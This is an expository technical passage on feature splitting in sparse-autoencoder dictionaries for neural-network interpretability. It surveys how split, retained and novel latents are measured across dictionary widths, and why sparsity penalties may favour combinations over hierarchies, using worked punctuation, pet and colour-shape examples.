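Many latents do not split when the dictionary grows. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents on embeddings of scientific abstracts, in which one vector stands for a whole abstract. With 16 active latents per abstract, over 1,100 latents from the smallest dictionary, more than a third of the total, had close counterparts at both larger sizes, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The number fell sharply when they allowed more active latents.

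A latent for O-type stars, which are very hot and bright, appeared once at each dictionary size and never split. A latent for periodicity also appeared at every size, but the largest dictionary added narrower latents alongside it, including one for nearly periodic changes in blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth).

O'Neill and colleagues also found an apparent split that was probably new coverage. All three dictionaries had a latent for luminous blue variables (LBVs), a type of unstable star. The largest dictionary also had latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi (LTB) models of the universe and Lyman-break galaxies (LBGs), and the closest match for both in the smaller dictionaries was the LBV latent. The three topics have little to do with each other, but their abbreviations are similar. Every new latent has a nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, even if it didn't split from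 that neighbour.

A more recent comparison found that even more latents persist as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary.

When a feature splits, it often splits into only a few latents. *Many Are My Names (2026)* puts the average at about 1.5 to 3 latents per feature, citing earlier measurements with k-sparse probes. Using a value of 2.5, it estimates that a latent carrying one part of a feature should fire on about 40% (1/2.5) of the relevant samples. This assumes that the latents divide the samples equally and without overlap, which may not hold for cases like base64.

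Other studies count live latents, with widely varying results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters (2026)* examined transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Between widths of about 4,000 and 32,000, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to width. A method that decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, however many were available. The paper presents this as evidence that the weight-based method avoids splitting. The evidence is suggestive, but some of the transcoders' extra latents could represent features that the smaller transcoders missed.

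In *ELROND (2026)*, which studies diffusion models (a type of image generator), most of the latents added in larger dictionaries never activated. Its autoencoders were trained on 50,000 gradients for a single concept, "monster", with 32 active latents per input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 latents to 65,536, the number that ever activated rose only from 1,497 to 9,228. This needn't conflict with the transcoder result, because one concept probably offers far fewer distinctions than general text does. In *Med-SegLens*, which studies networks that outline tumours on brain scans, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) found that larger dictionaries had more specific latents, but also a much higher share of dead ones.

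Latents in wider dictionaries also fire less often, as *Llama Scope (2024)* found for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the number of active latents per token is fixed, this drop follows mostly from the dictionary's width, so it is not by itself evidence of splitting. If 50 latents are active on each token, the average latent fires on 0.15% of tokens in a dictionary of 32,768 and on 0.04% in one four times as wide, whether the additional latents split old ones, cover something new or are dead.

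## How can splitting be detected and measured?

Whether a latent counts as split, retained or new depends on how researchers match it to the latents of another dictionary. To establish a split, they need evidence that several narrow latents together cover the inputs that activate the broad latent, and that the broad latent has no counterpart in the larger dictionary. Most measures compare only two latents at a time, so they can't establish a split by themselves.

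In an invented example, a narrow dictionary has a punctuation latent (the parent) that fires on 100 tokens. A wide dictionary has three latents in its place (the children), for commas, periods and question marks, which fire on 50, 30 and 15 of those tokens. The children never fire on the same token or outside the parent's 100 tokens, and none fires on the remaining 5. All activations have the same strength.

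### Comparing decoder directions

The measure that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity of decoder directions, because it needs only the two dictionaries' weights and no text. For each latent in one dictionary, a researcher computes the cosine with every latent in the other and keeps the highest value.

A child's direction includes its parent's, so the two should be close. Their cosine similarity depends on the relative lengths of the parent's part of the activation and the child's own. Suppose the activation on a comma is the sum of a general punctuation part of length 4 and a comma part of length 3, at right angles. The comma latent then has a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8, with the punctuation latent. If the lengths are 3 and 4 instead, the cosine drops to 0.6, although a comma is still a punctuation mark. A threshold of 0.7 would detect the split only in the first case.

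The nearest direction can also belong to an unrelated latent, as with the astronomical abbreviations that O'Neill and colleagues found.

A related measure needs only one dictionary. If a dictionary contains several fragments of one broad feature, their directions should lie close together. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, the average cosine was 0.166 higher for an ordinary autoencoder than for one trained to preserve the network's output instead of reconstructing its activations. Differences in the number of live latents did not explain the gap. Braun and colleagues call the measure a proxy for splitting, since latents with similar directions can still differ in meaning. It also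 can't show that a broader latent ever existed, because latents for commas and periods would lie close together whether or not a smaller dictionary had merged them.

### Comparing activations

Researchers can instead compare the tokens on which two latents fire. They run both dictionaries on the same text, write down each latent's activation on every token, and take the cosine of the two lists:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\,f_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_j(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_k(t)^2}}$$

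Here f_j(t) is the activation of latent j on token t, and each sum runs over all tokens. The result is 1 if the two latents always fire together in a fixed proportion, and 0 if they never fire together.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing latents by direction and by activation can give completely different results, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose two latents share a direction, but one fires only when a property is weak and the other only when it is strong. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation cosine is 0. Conversely, if two properties always occur together in equal strength and each has its own latent, the latents fire on exactly the same tokens, but their directions are at right angles.

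These are extreme cases. In GPT-2 Small dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, Leask and colleagues found that the two measures mostly agreed for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, with one measure explaining 87% of the variation in the other.

Splits cause a particular problem for activation cosines, because a perfect child still fires on only some of its parent's tokens. If a child copies the parent's activation on its own tokens and is silent elsewhere, the formula reduces to

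$$\rho(\text{parent},\text{child}) = \sqrt{m_{\text{child}}/m_{\text{parent}}}$$

where m is a latent's average squared activation. With equal strengths, this is the square root of the child's share of the parent's tokens.

Bricken and colleagues avoided this penalty with a masked version of the cosine. They computed the cosine twice, using only the tokens where the first latent fires and then only those where the second fires, and kept the larger value. In the example, the parent and the comma latent have identical activations on the 50 comma tokens, so the masked value is 1.

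| Child | Tokens | Plain cosine with parent | Masked cosine with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Period | 30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Question mark | 15 | 0.39 | 1 |

The masked measure finds all three children, but it is very permissive. When all activations are equally strong, it equals the square root of the fraction of the rarer latent's tokens on which both latents fire. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents when the value exceeded about 0.4, which requires an overlap of only 16%. A latent that fires on 50 tokens would need to share just over 8 of them with a more common latent. A latent that fired on every token at a steady strength would be linked to nearly all the others. The measure also does not account for how much of the parent a child covers, so a child that fires on a single token gets the same score as one that fires on 50.

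A simple improvement is to compare the parent with the sum of its children. In the example, the summed activations match the parent on 95 of its 100 tokens, which gives a plain cosine of 0.97. The researcher first has to choose which latents to add, and the masked measure is a reasonable way to find candidates.

Researchers can also compare latents by their effects on the network's output. They remove each latent's contribution, record how the output changes on every token, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if all the later computation is linear, this cosine equals the activation cosine multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. In that case it can't exceed the activation cosine, so the comma latent would score at most 0.71 with its parent even if both had the same effect on commas. They also show that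 two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the part they share has no effect on the later layers.

### Matching latents one to one

Researchers often estimate how many latents survive in a wider dictionary by pairing the latents of the two dictionaries and counting the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Two pairing rules are common. Maximum matching pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, which several latents may share. Exclusive matching uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

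Both can misclassify the example. With plain activation cosines and a threshold of 0.7, maximum matching pairs the parent with the comma latent at 0.71 and counts the parent as retained, even though the parent has split and the comma latent covers only half of its tokens. The cosine is the square root of the share of the parent's tokens that a child covers, so any child covering more than 49% passes. At a threshold of 0.95, a child would need to cover about 90%, which makes this mistake much less likely.

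The period and question-mark latents have cosines of 0.55 and 0.39, so a researcher who starts from the wide dictionary finds no match for them and may call them new. The researcher would then count one retained latent, two new ones and no splits.

Exclusive matching has the same problem. Only one child can match the parent, so the other two must either stay unmatched or match latents unrelated to punctuation. The rule is sensible for checking whether two dictionaries contain the same latents, but it cannot represent a split, in which one latent corresponds to several.

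Researchers can reduce these errors by matching in both directions and checking coverage. If the parent's best match covers only half of the parent's tokens, and other latents in the wide dictionary fire almost only on the remaining tokens, "retained" is the wrong label for the parent.

### Counting how many latents a probe needs

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting within a single dictionary by counting how many latents it takes to predict a labelled property, a token's first letter. They trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. Then, for every k from 1 to 15, they kept the k latents with the largest weights, trained a new probe on those alone and recorded its F1 score. If adding the next latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split.

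Their clearest case comes from the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 105. Two latents align with a probe for words starting with L. One fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on those that start with an upper-case "L". The F1 score jumps when the probe can use both. For the letter N, the score stays roughly constant as the number of latents the probe can use (k) increases.

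Chanin and colleagues chose 0.03 after inspecting cases like this one, where real splits raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1. In this model's public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, they found more splits per letter when L0 was lower. They don't consider such splits a problem in themselves, since both latents are easy to find and some tasks may need the finer distinction.

In the invented example, a probe for the parent's 100 tokens has an F1 score of 0.67 with the comma latent alone. Adding the period latent raises it to 0.89, and adding the question-mark latent raises it to 0.97. Both increases are well above the 0.03 threshold, so the test correctly finds a three-way split. If the wide dictionary also had a latent for the last 5 tokens, adding it would raise the score by only 0.026, to 1, and the test would not count it. Small fragments therefore go undetected, even if there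 are many of them. Chanin and colleagues use a separate measure, based on removing latents, for cases where a broad latent loses a few of its tokens to narrow ones.

As with neurons, polysemanticity can look like splitting. If the first latent in a probe for punctuation fires on both punctuation and Korean text, adding a Korean latent with a negative weight would raise the probe's score by ruling out false positives. Researchers should check that the additional latent improves recall and fires on true cases that the others miss.

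The test needs labels, as Gurnee and colleagues' probes do. It also measures how a property divides in one dictionary, so linking a split to dictionary width requires repeating the test at several widths. Leask and colleagues trained one-latent probes at several widths on eight datasets, for properties such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text. Accuracy changed with width in a complicated way that varied between datasets, whereas it should fall steadily if wider dictionaries only divided these properties further. Wider dictionaries may also contain better latents for some properties that smaller ones represented poorly, which could explain the result.

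### Dividing a latent among several counterparts

Optimal transport is a way of comparing dictionaries that allows a latent to have several partners. The name comes from the problem of moving goods from a set of warehouses to a set of shops at the lowest total cost. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight, its average squared activation, and scale the weights in each dictionary to add up to one. Moving weight from latent j in one dictionary to latent k in the other has a cost of

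$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1-\rho(j,k))$$

per unit, which is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together. The method finds the cheapest plan that moves all of the first dictionary's weight and gives each latent in the second exactly its own weight. An extra term, whose size the researcher sets, spreads the plan a little more evenly and makes it easier to compute. The total cost measures how much the two dictionaries differ, and each entry of the plan gives the share of one latent that goes to another.

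In the example, if punctuation were the only subject in both dictionaries, the plan would send 52.6% of the parent to the comma latent, 31.6% to the period latent and 15.8% to the question-mark latent. These shares describe the split well without requiring any pair to pass a threshold. But they leave out the 5 tokens that no child covers, because each side's weights are scaled to add up to one. The average cost is about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 2, so even a nearly clean split looks like a large difference between the dictionaries. A low total cost is good evidence that two dictionaries match, but a high one could come from splits or from entirely different latents.

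The shares are less tidy in a full dictionary, where matching one latent limits the partners available to others. They also depend on the text. In a very small model trained on children's stories, the average cost of comparing the same trained dictionaries was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that their method represents splitting correctly in an idealised case like the one above. But their experiments compare dictionaries of equal width that differ in their random starting weights, so nobody has yet used the method to measure how splitting grows with width.

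### Predicting one dictionary's activations from the other's

If a latent has split, its children's activations determine whether the parent would fire, but the parent's activation doesn't determine which child would. Activations in a wide dictionary should therefore predict those in a narrow one better than the reverse.

In the example, adding up the children's activations predicts the parent correctly on 95 of 100 tokens, so the squared error is 5% of the error from always predicting zero. Predicting the children from the parent is less accurate. When the parent fires, the best guess for the comma latent is 0.5, since half of those tokens are commas, and the best guesses for the other two are 0.3 and 0.15. The combined squared error is 62% of the error from always predicting zero.

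Joh and Yu (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Beyond Top Words*, which uses sparse autoencoders to find the topics in a collection of documents. They trained the autoencoders on one embedding per document and kept only latents that a language model could describe accurately. For each pair of autoencoders, they fitted a linear prediction in both directions and measured the errors on held-out documents. They gave ten times more weight to errors on documents where the target latent was active, then divided the total by the error from always predicting zero.

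| Collection | Median difference in error (larger predicting smaller, minus the reverse) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online forum posts) | −0.111 | −0.223 to 0.052 |
| Web of Science (research abstracts) | −0.099 | −0.164 to −0.048 |
| Reuters (news stories) | −0.102 | −0.139 to −0.057 |

A negative number means the larger autoencoder predicted the smaller one better than the smaller one predicted the larger. The result is clear for the abstracts and news stories, but the interval for the forum posts includes zero.

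The asymmetry is consistent with splitting, but the larger autoencoders could also predict better because they have latents for subjects that the smaller ones lack, or simply because they supply more numbers to predict from. In the most widely separated pair on the forum posts, the smaller autoencoder had 8,192 latents with 4 active per document, and the larger had 20,480 with 32 active. After filtering for latents with accurate descriptions, 372 remained in the smaller one and 1,923 in the larger. Joh and Yu treat the test as a measure of how fine a dictionary is overall and warn that it is not direct evidence that individual latents split cleanly. A follow-up could check whether predicting each broad latent relies on a few narrow latents that divide its cases between them, or on many latents with little in common.

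### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish latents in a wide dictionary that capture new information from those that describe in finer detail what a narrow dictionary already represents. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum of its latents' contributions, so a researcher can build a hybrid that combines latents from two dictionaries. Adding a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow one should reduce the reconstruction error if the latent carries information the narrow dictionary lacks. If the narrow dictionary already has that information, the error should increase because the hybrid represents it twice.

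They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, all trained with the same sparsity penalty on 300 million tokens of web text:

| Dictionary width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first few dictionaries differ in L0 as well as width, and using more latents per token would by itself reduce the error. L0 hardly changes from 3,072 latents upwards, so the later improvements are easier to attribute to width.

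Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. They call a latent in the wider dictionary novel if its highest similarity to any latent in the narrower one is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it is above. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small after looking at how a latent's highest similarity relates to its effect on reconstruction error.

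Compared with the 768-latent dictionary, the 1,536-latent dictionary has 657 novel latents, or 43% of its total. This is somewhat more than the estimate of about a third that Bussmann and colleagues cite for a doubling in width. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where the novel latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than usual and the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found that the smaller dictionary's error also rose more on average across all 657 novel latents.

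The sorting works well for novel latents and less well for reconstruction latents. When the researchers added latents one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the error. So did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents, almost a third, although the method treats their information as already present.

Simple geometry suggests why the threshold lies near 0.7. If the comma activation from the earlier example has a punctuation part of length 3 and a comma part of length 4, a small dictionary that reconstructs only the punctuation part has a squared error of 4², or 16. Adding the comma latent supplies the missing comma part and a second copy of the punctuation part, so the error falls to 3², or 9. The latent therefore counts as novel, with a cosine of 0.6. If the two lengths are swapped, the cosine is 0.8 and the error rises from 9 to 16, so the latent counts as a reconstruction latent.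 The classification changes when the two parts are equal in length, at a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

A latent that results from a split can still count as novel if most of what it adds is new. For example, a comma latent that is a child of the punctuation latent is novel if what is specific to commas outweighs what they share with other punctuation. Some of the 657 novel latents may be children of this kind, in which case the 43% overstates how many cover entirely new subjects.

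The remaining work is to exchange the old latents for the new ones. Leask and colleagues build each hybrid in stages:

1. Add the novel latents from the wider dictionary one at a time.
2. Link every pair of latents from the two dictionaries whose decoder cosine is above the threshold.
3. Take each group that these links connect, remove its latents from the narrower dictionary and insert its latents from the wider one.

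The swap exchanges whole groups because replacing the punctuation latent with the comma latent alone would leave the hybrid without a latent for periods and question marks.

Adding all the novel latents from the dictionary of 1,536 reduces the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45, and raises L0. The swaps then lower L0 on average, since a narrow latent can replace several broader ones on a given token. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

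Swapping reduces the error on average over the whole sequence, but most individual swaps increase it. Adding the novel latents brings the error to about 2.45, and the larger dictionary's error is 2.22, so the swaps together must account for most of the remaining difference. A few swaps may reduce the error a lot while most increase it slightly. The wider dictionary's latents were also trained together, so a group could perform worse when it replaces old latents before the rest of its own dictionary is in place. In either case, a swap more reliably makes the description sparser than it reduces the error.

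The method also worked on two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the threshold had to be 0.4. This may be because a new latent can overlap with several old ones at once. For example, a latent that has a cosine of 0.4 with each of four mutually perpendicular directions has 64% of its squared length in the space they span. The old dictionary may therefore already represent most of the latent, even though no single cosine is high. Because the threshold differs between models, their shares of novel latents are not directly comparable.

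The share of reconstruction latents does not measure splitting. Some are near-copies, including a pair with a cosine of 0.99 that fire strongly on the same inputs. Others have high cosines with several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests composition. Because there are 879 reconstruction latents and only 768 latents in the smaller dictionary, at least 111 must share their closest match with another reconstruction latent. A group that shares a match can be called a split only after checking what its latents fire on.

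### The need for an equal-width baseline

Two dictionaries of the same width will differ if they are trained from different random seeds, which set their initial weights. One may have a single punctuation latent where the other has separate latents for commas and periods. A researcher who compares one narrow dictionary with one wide one can mistake this variation for an effect of width. In *Research update: sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, for example, six dictionaries ranging from 256 to 8,192 latents each had their own random initialisation, so any two differed in both width and initial weights.

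A baseline separates the effect of width from variation between training runs. To measure it, a researcher trains two dictionaries of the same width from different seeds and compares them using the same measure and threshold as in the comparison across widths. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents were reconstruction latents, so about 6% would count as novel with no change in width. Between dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 43% counted as novel, which is far above that baseline. If the baseline had been 40%, the 43% would have been almost no evidence that width matters.

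Apparent splits need a baseline too, because dictionaries of the same size can show the same pattern. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two 64-latent dictionaries and found a latent in each that responds to "mom", "dad" and "my". The transport plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. If the first dictionary had been wider, the first latent would have looked like a child that covers about half of its parent.

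Counting one-to-several matches in both directions helps here, as it does with networks of different sizes. The two counts should be about the same on average when the dictionaries have equal width.

One pair of dictionaries per width is not enough, because the baseline varies. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared family and animal stories using five seeds, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents. The baseline probably matters most for rare latents. In their larger models, the least active latents held about 10% of the total weight but accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between seeds. Splitting produces latents that fire less often than their parents, so the latents that researchers most want to trace across widths may also vary most between seeds.

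## Why does a larger dictionary split features?

A feature can split because of the network's own structure or because of the dictionary used to analyse it. Bricken and colleagues favour the first explanation. They conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of which form clusters with very similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it covers a whole cluster with one broader latent. If this is right, a large dictionary describes the network more precisely, though a small one is still a useful summary.

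In 2024 Demian Till argued that the sparse autoencoder itself could cause feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) summarises his argument that a sparse autoencoder with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves. One latent for a common combination usually adds less to the sparsity penalty than two latents for its parts. For example, the network might only have one direction for "the" and another for mathematics, while the dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematics. Such narrow latents would then be artefacts of the penalty.

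Both accounts explain why split latents have similar directions. Bricken and colleagues expect this because similar features have similar effects on the output. For example, several features for periods in different contexts would all make a space and a capital letter more likely next. On Till's account, the directions are similar because the combinations share a part. Cosine similarities therefore can't show which account is right, so it helps to start from examples in which the network's features are known.

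### Pets, dogs and cats

Suppose a network has features for pet, dog and cat, with directions p, d and c that have length one and lie at right angles. Its activation is p + d on a dog and p + c on a cat, and the two are equally common. Most other text involves none of these features, so the decoder's constant can't supply the pet direction and stays at zero. These are the best dictionaries of each kind, with averages over the pet inputs:

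| Dictionary | Squared error | Active latents | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for all pets | 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 |
| One latent for dogs, one for cats | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Separate latents for pet, dog and cat | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The single latent has to reconstruct every pet as the average of a dog and a cat, p + d/2 + c/2. For a dog, this reconstruction has half a unit too little d and half a unit too much c, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

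With two latents, the dog latent points along p + d and the cat latent along p + c. The encoder can detect dogs from the d component alone, so the dog latent doesn't activate on cats. One active latent reconstructs each input perfectly, but neither latent represents pets in general.

The three-latent dictionary matches the network exactly. It also reconstructs perfectly, but it needs two active latents for every pet, so its loss is higher than the two-latent dictionary's for any positive sparsity penalty. The pet latent disappears when the dictionary grows from one latent to two, and adding a third doesn't restore it, even though the network represents pets in general.

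When features vary in strength, the pet latent can return, but only if the sparsity penalty is small enough. Suppose the dog part is 1 on half of the dogs and 2 on the other half, while the pet part stays at 1. A single dog latent has a fixed direction, so it can't match both p + d and p + 2d, and the best direction leaves an average squared error of about 0.07 on dogs. Separate pet and dog latents remove this error because each can vary on its own, but they raise the sum of activations on dogs from about 1.8 to 2.5. With the standard loss, the separate latents are worthwhile on dogs only if the penalty weight λ is below about 0.1.

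Even then, the dictionary does better with one latent along p + d, for weakly dog-like inputs, and another along p + 2d, for strongly dog-like ones. One active latent then reconstructs each of these dogs perfectly, and the activations sum to 1.8 on average. A dog of intermediate strength, p + 1.5d, is an equal mixture of the two directions, and its activations also sum to about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for separate pet and dog latents. Varying strength can therefore lead to a finer split instead of restoring the hierarchy.

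### Colours and shapes

The sparsity penalty can also merge features that don't form a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active on every object. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active. If the directions have length one and lie at right angles, the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1.41 with no change in the reconstruction.

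The new latents are compositions, which take up more of the dictionary than a split hierarchy does. Representing dogs and cats takes two latents, or three if the dictionary keeps a general pet latent. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents if each is represented separately, but 100 if every combination has its own. Composition should therefore become more common as dictionaries grow and have latents to spare, while a hierarchy can split as soon as there is room for the child latents.

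A dictionary can also add combinations one at a time. With seven latents, it could represent the three colours, the three shapes and blue squares, provided that the blue and square latents don't activate on blue squares. If all nine combinations are equally common, the average number of active latents falls only from 2 to 1.89. If half of all objects are blue squares, it falls to 1.5, so common combinations are the most likely to get their own latents.

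Those latents could otherwise have gone to rare features. If a combination of two features occurs on one token in 100 and the penalty weight is λ = 0.1, giving the combination its own latent lowers the average loss by about 0.0006 per token. Giving a latent to an uncaptured feature of the same strength that occurs on one token in 10,000 lowers it by only about 0.0001. The uncaptured feature would have to occur about once in 1,600 tokens to lower the loss as much as the combination does. A wide dictionary may therefore have many latents for variations on common subjects while still lacking one for a rare subject that the network represents.

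Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from two round, random clouds, so the data had only two features by construction, one for each cloud. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra latents describe parts of the random scatter more closely, and they can't correspond to finer features because the data has none.

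This doesn't show that the splits in language models are artefacts too. Makelov and colleagues did find a suspicious case in GPT-2 Small, where the order of the names in a sentence, a property with only two values, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that overlapped little with the others' sets, and the researchers could see no meaning in the sets. Still, the network might treat those sets differently for reasons that people don't understand. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether these latents have different effects.

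### Could the network use the combinations itself?

Bricken and colleagues took seriously the possibility that splitting is an artefact. They were surprised to find hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts. They explain that a network could represent "the" in physics with either a compositional code, which has one feature for "the" and another for physics, or a local code, which has a single feature for the pair. They accept that the penalty may make the dictionary's code more local than the network's, in which case a better method might recover the separate parts.

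However, they believe that the network also partly uses local codes, because these allow sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible next token. Suppose "Lagrangian" should gain 4 points after "the" in a physics text and none anywhere else. If "the" and physics are separate features, their contributions must add up to 4, so each might add 2. "Lagrangian" then also gains 2 points after "the" in a cookbook, which makes its odds about seven times higher than they should be, unless another feature cancels the effect. A single feature for "the" in physics texts can add all 4 points there and none elsewhere.

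This is a reason for a network to learn such features, but it doesn't show that the network has learned them. The argument is most convincing for a one-layer model, where the layer's output goes almost directly into the next-token scores. In a deeper network, a later layer can combine separate features for "the" and physics before the network makes its prediction, so the argument is weaker for narrow latents found halfway through a large model.

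Some combinations of a word and its context are more plausible features than others. Bricken and colleagues mention "die", which is a definite article in German and has unrelated meanings in English. A single "die" feature would be of little use, since the German and English words share almost nothing but their spelling. "The" means much the same in physics and mathematics, so a separate feature for each field is harder to justify.

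### Counting bits instead of active latents

If the sparsity penalty is too generous to combinations, a better measure of simplicity might tell the useful ones from the rest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length, the number of bits needed to send a network's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they choose the one with the shortest message. A rough upper limit on its length is

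$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

where D is the dictionary width. Each active latent takes B bits to send its strength and log₂ D bits to identify it. Fewer active latents shorten the message, but every identification takes more bits in a wider dictionary. With B = 7, the formula gives the following lengths for GPT-2 Small:

| What the sender transmits | Numbers sent | Dictionary width | Bits per token |
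|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| The active latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257 to the power 128 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last case, but that figure comes from multiplying the two bracketed terms instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder has the shortest message with either figure. The comparison slightly favours it, because its reconstruction leaves out 7% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods leave out none.

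To decide whether a combination deserves its own latent, they use a more precise calculation for features that are either present or absent. Let A be present on a share p_A of inputs, B on a share p_B, and both on a share p_AB. The average number of bits for one latent that fires on a share p of inputs is its entropy,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Two latents, one for A and one for B, need H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits. The alternative has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, and needs

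$$H(p_A-p_{AB})+H(p_B-p_{AB})+H(p_{AB})$$

The combination gets its own latent if this second total is smaller. The average number of active latents is always lower with three, by p_AB, so sparsity alone would always favour the combination. Description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough. If each is present on 10% of inputs, for example:

| Inputs with both A and B | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Active latents, three-latent dictionary | Bits, two-latent dictionary | Bits, three-latent dictionary |
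|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The balance changes at about 2.5%, when the features occur together roughly two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

This is a sensible rule for a single pair, but it doesn't prevent composition in the colour and shape example. The six latents each fire on a third of the objects and need 5.5 bits in total, while the nine latents each fire on a ninth and need only 4.5. The six need more because the calculation sends each latent separately, using six yes-or-no messages to describe an object that has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that named one of three colours and one of three shapes would need 3.2 bits, the same as naming one of the nine combinations, so the six-latent dictionary would no longer be at a disadvantage.

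Ayonrinde and colleagues send latents separately so that a person can understand each one without considering the others. But they allow an exception, in which the sender transmits a child feature only when its parent is present. If "animal" is active on 10% of inputs and "bird" on half of those, an ordinary dictionary with one latent for birds and another for other animals needs 0.573 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and then whether the animal is a bird, takes 0.569. This hierarchical description is never longer, and here it is slightly shorter even though it is less sparse, with an average of 0.15 active latents per input instead of 0.10.

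They tried the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Very sparse, wide autoencoders learned latents that resembled whole digits, and narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but pen strokes are easy to recognise. With language models, nobody can look at a picture to check whether the dictionary that gives the shortest description has the right parts.

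### Why an optimal dictionary can't keep a hierarchy

In the pet example, a dictionary without a pet latent had a lower loss than one with it. Dorrell proves more generally that a dictionary at a minimum of the standard loss can't contain both a parent latent and a child latent that fires only when the parent does.

The proof assumes the usual constraints, that decoder directions have length one and activations can't be negative. It also assumes that training reaches a minimum and that the activations for each input are the best possible, not just the best an encoder can compute. It makes no assumption about how the network produced the data.

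At a minimum, no small change to the dictionary can lower the loss, so it's enough to find one that does. Take a dictionary with a pet latent and a dog latent, with an angle θ between their directions, and change it as follows:

1. Tilt the dog latent's direction slightly towards the pet direction, by adding ε times the pet direction to it, where ε is a small number.
2. On every dog, lower the pet latent's activation by ε times the dog latent's activation. The reconstruction stays the same, because the dog latent now supplies the missing part.
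3. Shorten the dog direction to length one again, and raise the dog latent's activation to compensate. For small ε, this raises it by a fraction of about ε cos θ.

If the dog latent's activation was a, the sum of activations falls by about ε(1 − cos θ)a. This reduction is positive unless cos θ = 1, in which case the two latents have the same direction and one is redundant. In the original example, where the directions are at right angles, a tilt of ε = 0.1 lowers the pet activation from 1 to 0.9 and raises the dog activation only from 1 to 1.005.

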